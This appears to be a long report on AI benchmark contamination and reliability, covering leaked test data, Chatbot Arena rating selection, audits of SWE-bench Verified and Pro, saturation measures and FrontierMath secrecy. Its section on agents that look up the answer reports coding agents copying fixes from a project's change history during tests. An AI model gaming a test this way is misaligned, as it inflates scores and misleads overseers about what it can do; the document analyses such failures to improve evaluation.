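Rewording a test does not always remove the advantage of having seen leaked material. Divyansh Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, created 2,048 groups of new coding tasks with four options each. The right option depended on a private record that nobody could work out from the task. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the records for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on the same tasks. Having seen the record raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points, where guessing would be expected to score 25%. The gain was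 about the same after Singh reworded the tasks, and somewhat smaller on average after deeper changes to their structure. The leaked facts stayed true however the task was worded, so a steady score on a reworded test does not prove that a model hasn't seen leaked material.

Leaked questions can also raise scores less than a large amount of ordinary training does. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of a small Qwen model on six benchmarks. A version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3%. A version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%, and one trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%.

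### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence about current models. It tested four *base models*, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a test question and then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. On HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI used for Codex, it reproduced the benchmark's misspelling "examble". It recited 96% of the problems with their official solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9%.

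To measure how much recited questions had raised the scores, the researchers marked every answer to those questions wrong. ERNIE's average on 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first place to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

Marking recited questions wrong is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, between ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it recited and on the rest:

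| | Share of questions recited | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96% | 100% | 100% (six problems) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80% | 92% | 87% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it did not recite. It may have been trained on those too, since models do not recite all their training data, so the table does not rule out an advantage from having seen the questions. But the 16.6-point penalty could be much larger than that advantage.

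Contamination changes a ranking only if some models have more of it than others. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks, and no model moved more than three places. However, all 47 models predate 2025, and the gap between ERNIE and DeepSeek suggests that contamination may now vary much more between models.

Solutions to SWE-bench tasks have leaked, and agent benchmarks can also leak through their hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. It does not specify how high or low each voice may go, but the hidden tests check this. *Benchleaking* reports that when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was prompted to list its instructions, its answer included the right range for all four voices.

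A music student might guess those ranges, so this example is weak on its own. But during normal work on 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules on nine, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, who also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model kept following the old rule. If the model had only been making a sensible guess, it should have dropped it when the instructions changed.

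### Training on the test task

A model can also learn the form of a test and so do better on questions from it that it has never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the half left out of training. On TrueDetective, a separate set of mysteries, accuracy stayed at about 28%, barely above guessing. The model therefore showed no sign of getting better at solving mysteries in general, although TrueDetective may have been too hard to reveal a modest improvement. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions used in training, and these may also account for part of the gain on MuSR.

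A model can be trained on the test task without seeing copies of the test, even reworded ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much such training had contributed to apparent progress. They divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and answers to the main training data, or choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores.

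Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers had to separate its effect from that of the training material. They fitted this formula:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the level (on the same logarithmic scale) at which models start to do better than guessing, α is how fast accuracy rises after that, and *r* is the accuracy from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power.

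The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, the lead had shrunk to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

| Lead of newer models, in points | Before equal training | After equal training |
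|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |

The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training. Models with more computing power still scored higher after the extra training, so it did not simply make all the models alike.

The researchers also created a gap on purpose by training copies of older models on the same material. The copies outscored the unmodified originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, leads similar to those of the newer models. When both groups then received the extra training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

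Leaked questions probably don't explain most of the gap on MMLU. Evaluators often run HellaSwag and the science test ARC without showing the model a list of options, and check which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear lead under this method, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers presented the same questions as lettered multiple choice. On MMLU, removing the lettered options cut their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led with either method. They had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but had not necessarily gained knowledge.

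Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models, but all three families followed much the same trend after they were given the same extra training.

Practice for the test also affected how suddenly abilities seemed to appear. Small models tend to score no better than chance on MMLU until they are trained with a certain amount of computing power, and then improve quickly. After practice on 64,000 examples, the improvement began at about a twentieth of that computing power. Some of the apparent sudden learning therefore came from learning how to take the test.

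The best models may still have been improving, because the study compares models at equal computing power and developers were using more of it. The models it studied are also old now, and outsiders usually cannot apply the correction to the leading closed models because they cannot train them further.

### When practice is real learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider training on the test task cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers let everyone do it, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to prepare. The researchers would likewise give every model the same preparation, partly because they doubt that anyone could enforce a ban.

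Whether such practice is useful depends on what people take the score to mean. A company that wants a model to fix bugs benefits when the model has practised on thousands of other bugs. But someone who treats MMLU as a measure of knowledge will be misled if the score rose because the model got better at choosing answer letters.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, to see whether the gain carries over. In their experiments, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, so at least some of the improvement was real learning about programming. Training on MuSR brought no such benefit. They also consider the objection that narrow learning may be enough if developers can train models on every common task. Such models could well be useful, but their benchmark scores would still be a poor guide to their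 performance on uncommon tasks.

Another check is to change familiar tasks slightly. Lo and Lo's MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. *Benchleaking* ran both versions and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops are consistent with too much practice on the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

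### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A developer can also raise a score without any training, by testing many versions and publishing the best. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, the site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. Ranking models by how often they win would be unfair, since some face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model a single rating *R* and predicts the result of a vote from the difference:

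P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The curve relating rating gaps to win rates is the same S-shaped one as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91%. A 10-point lead can be enough to move a model up several places in the ranking, but that model wins only 51.4% of the time.

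Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating will be about 200 points above C's. A should win about 76% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

### The best of 27 entries

A rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a developer enters several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best rating will on average exceed the true one by:

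| Number of equally good entries | Average excess, in standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A single entry has only a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above its true level. With 27 entries, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%, and the best entry will exceed its true level by about two standard deviations on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the published rating will be about 20 points too high.

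*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Google had ten private versions, and no academic laboratory had any. Developers did not have to publish the results of these tests. The study drew on about two million votes and a record of which anonymous models appeared on the site from January to March 2025.

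Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. To show the effect of choosing the best result, they entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical entries overlapped, so the difference between their ratings was noise. This is true, but a developer who can choose the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from that noise.

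A simulation in the study suggested that testing ten versions could add about 100 points, though another passage gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena's better objection was that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, an amount the researchers chose themselves. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in after release.

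The Bradley-Terry formula supports a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal entries would be rated about 14 points too high. For luck alone to produce a 100-point gain from ten versions, the standard deviation would have to be about 65 points, far above the 6 points expected with that many votes.

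If the versions differ in ability, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The measured ratings would then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points, and the highest-rated of 27 versions would be about 36 points above the average. About 25 of those points would reflect a better model, and the other 11 would be luck, which new votes would gradually remove.

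LMArena says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model in this way. But new votes from the same kind of user cannot show whether the winning version is worse at other things.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they did not find it better than models ranked below it, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", which was not the version available to users.

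In a statement about the episode quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons, promised to add the released version to the leaderboard and said it was updating its policy.

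The dispute is separate from the question of lucky ratings, because the experimental version's rating would not have applied to the model that people could download, even if unlimited votes had confirmed its rank.

### Who gets the data

Chatbot Arena also gives developers useful training material, because they can see what users ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Developers can collect more data by testing private versions, and the site also showed some companies' models more often. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a single day's votes, compared with a peak of 3.3% for one from the small company Reka.

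LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The study counts fully open-source models, which account for 8.9% of the data, separately from other models with downloadable weights, which account for 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

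Chatbot Arena's data are valuable to developers partly because users repeat requests. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model on the same amount of material, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from the site. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests collected from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without the site's data won 23.5% of comparisons with one of Meta's Llama models, compared with 42.7% for the 30% copy and 49.9% for the 70% copy. Their MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the site's data did not improve the model's general knowledge.

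The win rate had risen by 112%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of requests and a model judge, so the experiment does not show that a developer could make the same gain with human voters. ArenaHard's rankings normally agree closely with LMArena's, but they might not for a model trained on this kind of request. The experiment is good evidence that the data help a model score higher with a model judge on similar requests, but weaker evidence that they raise its rating on LMArena.

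### Retired models and new rules

Bradley-Terry ratings can also become inaccurate when models leave the site. The formula compares models that were never paired through their shared opponents, which works only if the votes test the same abilities. But the mix of requests changes, with Russian ones rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is unusually good at Russian would benefit from this increase only if it were still receiving votes.

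Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed was enough to alter the ranking of the others.

In its reply, LMArena said that it planned to mark retired models clearly and to state in its rules that every developer may test several versions before release. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would also label the released model's rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including limiting developers to perhaps three private versions at a time and publishing every result. LMArena answered that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

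Under the planned rule, a developer could test exactly ten versions without getting the provisional label. If all ten were equally good and the noise in their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would start out about 15 points too high.

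## SWE-bench from adoption to withdrawal

SWE-bench, short for "software engineering benchmark", became the standard test of how well models can program. OpenAI helped improve it in 2024, but in February 2026 it told the industry to stop relying on one version, and that July it said the same of another. The reasons were that solutions had leaked and that many of the hidden tests failed repairs that worked.

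### How a bug report becomes a task

Each SWE-bench task begins with a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that a developer later fixed. The developer's change contained the repair and software tests for it. SWE-bench collects such changes from 12 open-source Python projects and restores each project to its state before the repair. A model is given the report and the old code, but not the tests.

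OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and passes after the developer's repair, so it checks whether the model has fixed the bug. The other set passes both before and after the developer's repair, so it checks whether the model has broken anything else. A model's repair counts only if it passes both sets.

Grading with hidden tests works well when the tests check exactly what the bug report describes. A user of the mathematics software SymPy reported that a function crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that input and checks the result, so any working fix will pass.

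But developers write these tests to check their own fixes, not other people's. In one case, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, asked why a setting called "copy" had no effect. The developers decided to phase out the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning with their exact wording. A model isn't given the discussion in which they chose that wording, so it would have to guess it.

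In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject a valid repair and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped every task in which any reviewer found a serious problem, 68.3% in all. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024.

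OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. The new set had fewer long tasks, which explains some of the difference. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

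The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task was to correct a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignored type hints. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original developer created but which is not mentioned in the bug report. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

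In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the task didn't describe. For example, a single change fixed three bugs in a SymPy function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often failed even when they fixed the bug described.

These figures imply a ceiling for a *fair solver*, one that repairs what the report describes without knowing or guessing what else the tests require:

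flawed tasks ≈ 0.594 × 138 ≈ 82

ceiling ≈ (500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 84%

The top score was therefore about three points below the most that a fair solver could expect, assuming the other 362 tasks were sound. OpenAI did not audit those tasks, and choosing tasks that o3 failed would have missed any whose tests were too weak, because o3 would have passed them. Choosing failed tasks also concentrates the faulty ones, as the difficulty filter for Humanity's Last Exam did, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark.

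A model can still score above 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which together account for 6.2 points. The tests for one of them require a setting called edit_only that the task description doesn't call for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

OpenAI then tested three models for leaked solutions. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that could have come only from the tested model's training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original repairs exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and repair when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions during the test, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.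 OpenAI published examples of strong contamination, but not the number of tasks affected.

Having seen the solutions in training helps a model most on the flawed tasks. A model that has seen the original fix will know to name its function get_annotation, while a model that programs better but hasn't seen the fix will fail. OpenAI concluded that further gains on Verified would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores on it.

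Later scores were well above the ceiling. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists results reported by the models' developers, including 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. That is 475 of the 500 tasks, so if OpenAI's count is right, the model passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered the repairs or guessed the habits of the projects' developers, or OpenAI may have wrongly judged some of the tasks impossible.

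### The rise of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report scores on SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed to avoid both of Verified's problems. Scale Labs' paper *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The public tasks use code whose licences Scale hoped would discourage companies from training on it. Scale also had people write a fuller description of each task, with a list of requirements and any names the tests depended on. The original repairs averaged 107 lines across four files.

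The Center for AI Safety added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard, noting in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that developers were already switching to it from Verified. OpenAI had checked it for leaked solutions and found fewer and less severe cases than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise probably came from better test settings. GPT-5 scored the initial 23.3% when Scale launched the test, but it has 41.8% on Scale's current leaderboard, where most models have no cost limit and may take up to 250 turns. GPT-5's 18.5-point gain is about a third of the rise in the best score.

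### The second audit

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running the code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task, and 249 tasks, or 34.1%, were judged broken. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

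Some of the flaws were tiny. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would have 70 points. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least 10 points from broken tasks. The minimum depends on whose count is right:

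| Share of tasks broken | Most points available from sound tasks | Fewest points from broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (agents and a researcher) | 72.6 | 7.7 |
| 30% (OpenAI's summary) | 70.0 | 10.3 |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 65.9 | 14.4 |

The true number is probably higher, since no model is likely to have solved every sound task. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, 17 of its 80.3 points would have come from broken ones.

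However, a model can pass some broken tasks without memory or luck, because "broken" also covers tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Without those tasks, the broken share falls to 24.7% and the minimum to about 5 points. Those 5 points are harder to explain because they come from tasks on which a correct repair could fail.

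### An independent check and Scale's reply

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both audits. When it abandoned Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score. It withdrew its support for Pro on July 8, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Morph lists that model at 64.6% on Pro and Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%.

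Aggarwal and Hu (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, reached similar figures with a different method. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and hidden tests and asked whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models' answers were no. This method flagged 35% of the public tasks in Pro and 23% of the tasks in Verified, even though OpenAI's reviewers had already screened Verified for this fault.

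On tasks already known to be either too strict or sound, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These errors should roughly cancel on Verified, where the pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. If 115 were really too strict, the pair would catch about 102 of them and wrongly flag about 15 others, for a total of 117. But the tasks known to be sound were ones that at least 90% of the top agents solve, and the pair may make more mistakes on harder ones.

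Aggarwal and Hu therefore also had Claude loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed repairs from the top 30 entries on Verified's leaderboard. With the looser tests, 61% of these repairs passed, enough to raise the entries' scores by 7 to 12 points. Some of them would have passed any loosened test. When the researchers made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed repairs passed. The large gap between the two rates still supports OpenAI's conclusion that faulty tests caused many of the failures.

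Weak tests push scores the other way. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier study, SWE-ABS, in which stricter tests rejected about 20% of the repairs that Verified had accepted from its top 30 entries. For an entry with 80%, that is a loss of 16 points. The two kinds of error could partly cancel in the average, but they fall on different tasks and models, and in SWE-ABS all 30 entries changed rank. (Many repairs that pass the tests would also be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, as METR found.)

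Scale AI replied by rebuilding the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that AI audits had flagged. If the instructions left something out, they added it. Then a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, had to solve the task from the new text. If the fault lay in the tests, they usually discarded the task, since rewriting the tests was against their rules. In the end they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89:

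| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or set-up | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

This adds up to 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But 223 of the repairs changed only the files used for grading, for example to stop the software from running a project's entire test collection. Excluding the grading software and "other" categories leaves 212 tasks with faulty instructions or tests, or 29% of the original 731, which is almost the same as OpenAI's estimate. Scale had an incentive to defend its product, so its repairs are the best evidence that OpenAI's motives did not distort the result. Those motives may still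 have influenced which benchmark OpenAI audited and when.

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, failing about four. Flaws in the tasks must have caused many of the earlier failures, though the fuller instructions have also made some tasks easier. Models' scores still range from 52.9% to 98.0% on a harder set of 51 tasks.

### Agents that look up the answer

Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's retraction, for a different reason. The Decoder reported that some models had copied the solution from the project's history. Each task's environment included the project's full change history, including the later fix, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve, the company behind the rival test DeepSWE, had published similar findings in May. According to Morph, Datacurve caught Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copying solutions this way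 on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

The ranking changed when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on Pro. After the switch, Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

A model that copies a solution might have been able to solve the task without it. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked access to the site, the model still passed 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114. Scale now blocks internet access during the test, except for the connection to the model, and grades each repair in a fresh copy of the project so that nothing else the agent changed can affect the result.

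Other agent tests have had similar faults, including τ-bench, whose grader accepted empty responses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reported that case and introduced the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* for designers, which covers how a task is set up and how the grader decides whether an agent has succeeded. Zhu and colleagues based the checklist on their experience of building benchmarks, a survey of good practice and faults reported by others. Such faults can make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100%, so an agent that should score 20% might score 40%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking test with unusually complicated grading, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

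Checking a benchmark before its release may not be enough. SWE-bench Pro had three rounds of human checks, but its faults did the most damage once agents could solve nearly all the sound tasks or find the solutions in their environment.

### What developers report now

Developers have not settled on a single replacement. According to Morph, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with scores for Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and a test of its own, but none for either version of SWE-bench. OpenAI has published no Pro score for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic still reported 89.9% on Pro for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, more than two months after OpenAI's retraction. If that score covers the original 731 tasks and 30% of them are broken, at least about 20 of those percentage points came from broken tasks.

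Artificial Analysis added DeepSWE to its coding index in June and removed it in October. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists three tests with equal weight. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same tasks as version 4.0 but corrects graders that had rejected valid solutions. In SWE-Atlas-QnA, agents explain how a piece of software works. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, has 132 unpublished tasks graded on whether a maintainer would accept the change. Agents may use the internet, but they score zero if they look up the original repair.

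Some newer benchmarks also check their graders before scoring any model. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark instead of taking them from old bug reports. The grader must give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. Nearly half of the tasks also include trial repairs that the grader must judge correctly. Some of these are lazy or deliberately deceptive, while others are valid alternatives to the reference solution, and a repair of the second kind would have exposed the get_annotation problem immediately.

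Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% on this test and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, but selecting for difficulty also tends to let in faulty tasks. The half of the tasks without trial repairs is less protected against this.

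## How tests wear out and how they are renewed

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models' scores cluster so close to its ceiling that they no longer show which model is better. MMLU became saturated when the leading models all reached about 88%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks, most of them from developers' release reports or widely cited papers, and found high or very high saturation in 29.

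They measured it with an index that compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the estimated error of the gap between the two scores. If the five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

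The result depends heavily on how they estimate the error. The usual formula for a standard error divides by the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Their formula therefore treats a benchmark with 500 items as if it had about 22. Suppose the best model scores 80% on those 500 items and the fifth scores 75%:

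| Items counted | Error of the gap | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 59 points | 0.99 | very high |
| 22 (the default) | 12.5 points | 0.85 | high |
| 500 (all of them) | 2.6 points | 0.03 | low |

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice mattered by recalculating the index with the full item count. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Counting more items always lowers the index, so the other 49 must have moved to a less saturated category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

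The study is therefore more reliable for identifying the most worn benchmarks than for counting how many are worn out. The default also seems too cautious, because in the example the best model would have to lead the fifth by about 25 points for the gap to reach twice its error. The full count is probably not cautious enough, since it doesn't account for related questions or differences between harnesses.

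Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a larger benchmark a lower saturation index for the same scores. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but this difference could be due to chance.

### A mastered task or a blunt test

The index does not measure how high the scores are. If the top five models all scored between 20% and 22% on 500 items, the index would be 0.97, even though the models got most of the items wrong. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*. Better models could spread the scores out again.

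Scores near the ceiling of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task, but they can also mean that the test is too small or too easy to show differences that still matter. Suppose one model fails 1 task in 100 and another fails 1 in 500. A company that handles a million requests would much prefer the second, but on a 500-item benchmark they would score about 99.0% and 99.8%, a difference of four answers. Faulty items can also create a false ceiling, as they did at about 84% on SWE-bench Verified.

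Reading the remaining failures helps tell these cases apart. If most of them come from faulty questions, the designer has to repair the test. If they are real mistakes, more questions of the same kind would show which models make them more often. If hardly any failures remain, the designer needs a different task.

### Keeping the questions private

A *private test set* keeps questions out of training data. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that private tests last longer, because there would be a 7% chance of that result if private tests had the same 48% saturation rate as the whole group.

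Keeping a test secret is meant to ensure that a high score comes from ability and not from having seen the answers. A private mathematics test should still saturate as models get better at mathematics.

FrontierMath shows how hard this is to guarantee. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark has 338 problems, all but 12 of them private. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in 2025 OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest section, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20.

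The held-back problems allow a check, because a model trained on the other 28 should do better on those than on the held-back ones. The check is weak with so few problems. If an OpenAI model solved about half of each group, the gap between the groups would have a standard error of about 15 points, so even a 25-point advantage could be luck. There is no evidence here that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer with access to them can also benefit without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model, which competitors without access cannot do.

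Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. After a second review of a sample of FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, released in June, changed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Outsiders had found the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, but few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could read FrontierMath's.

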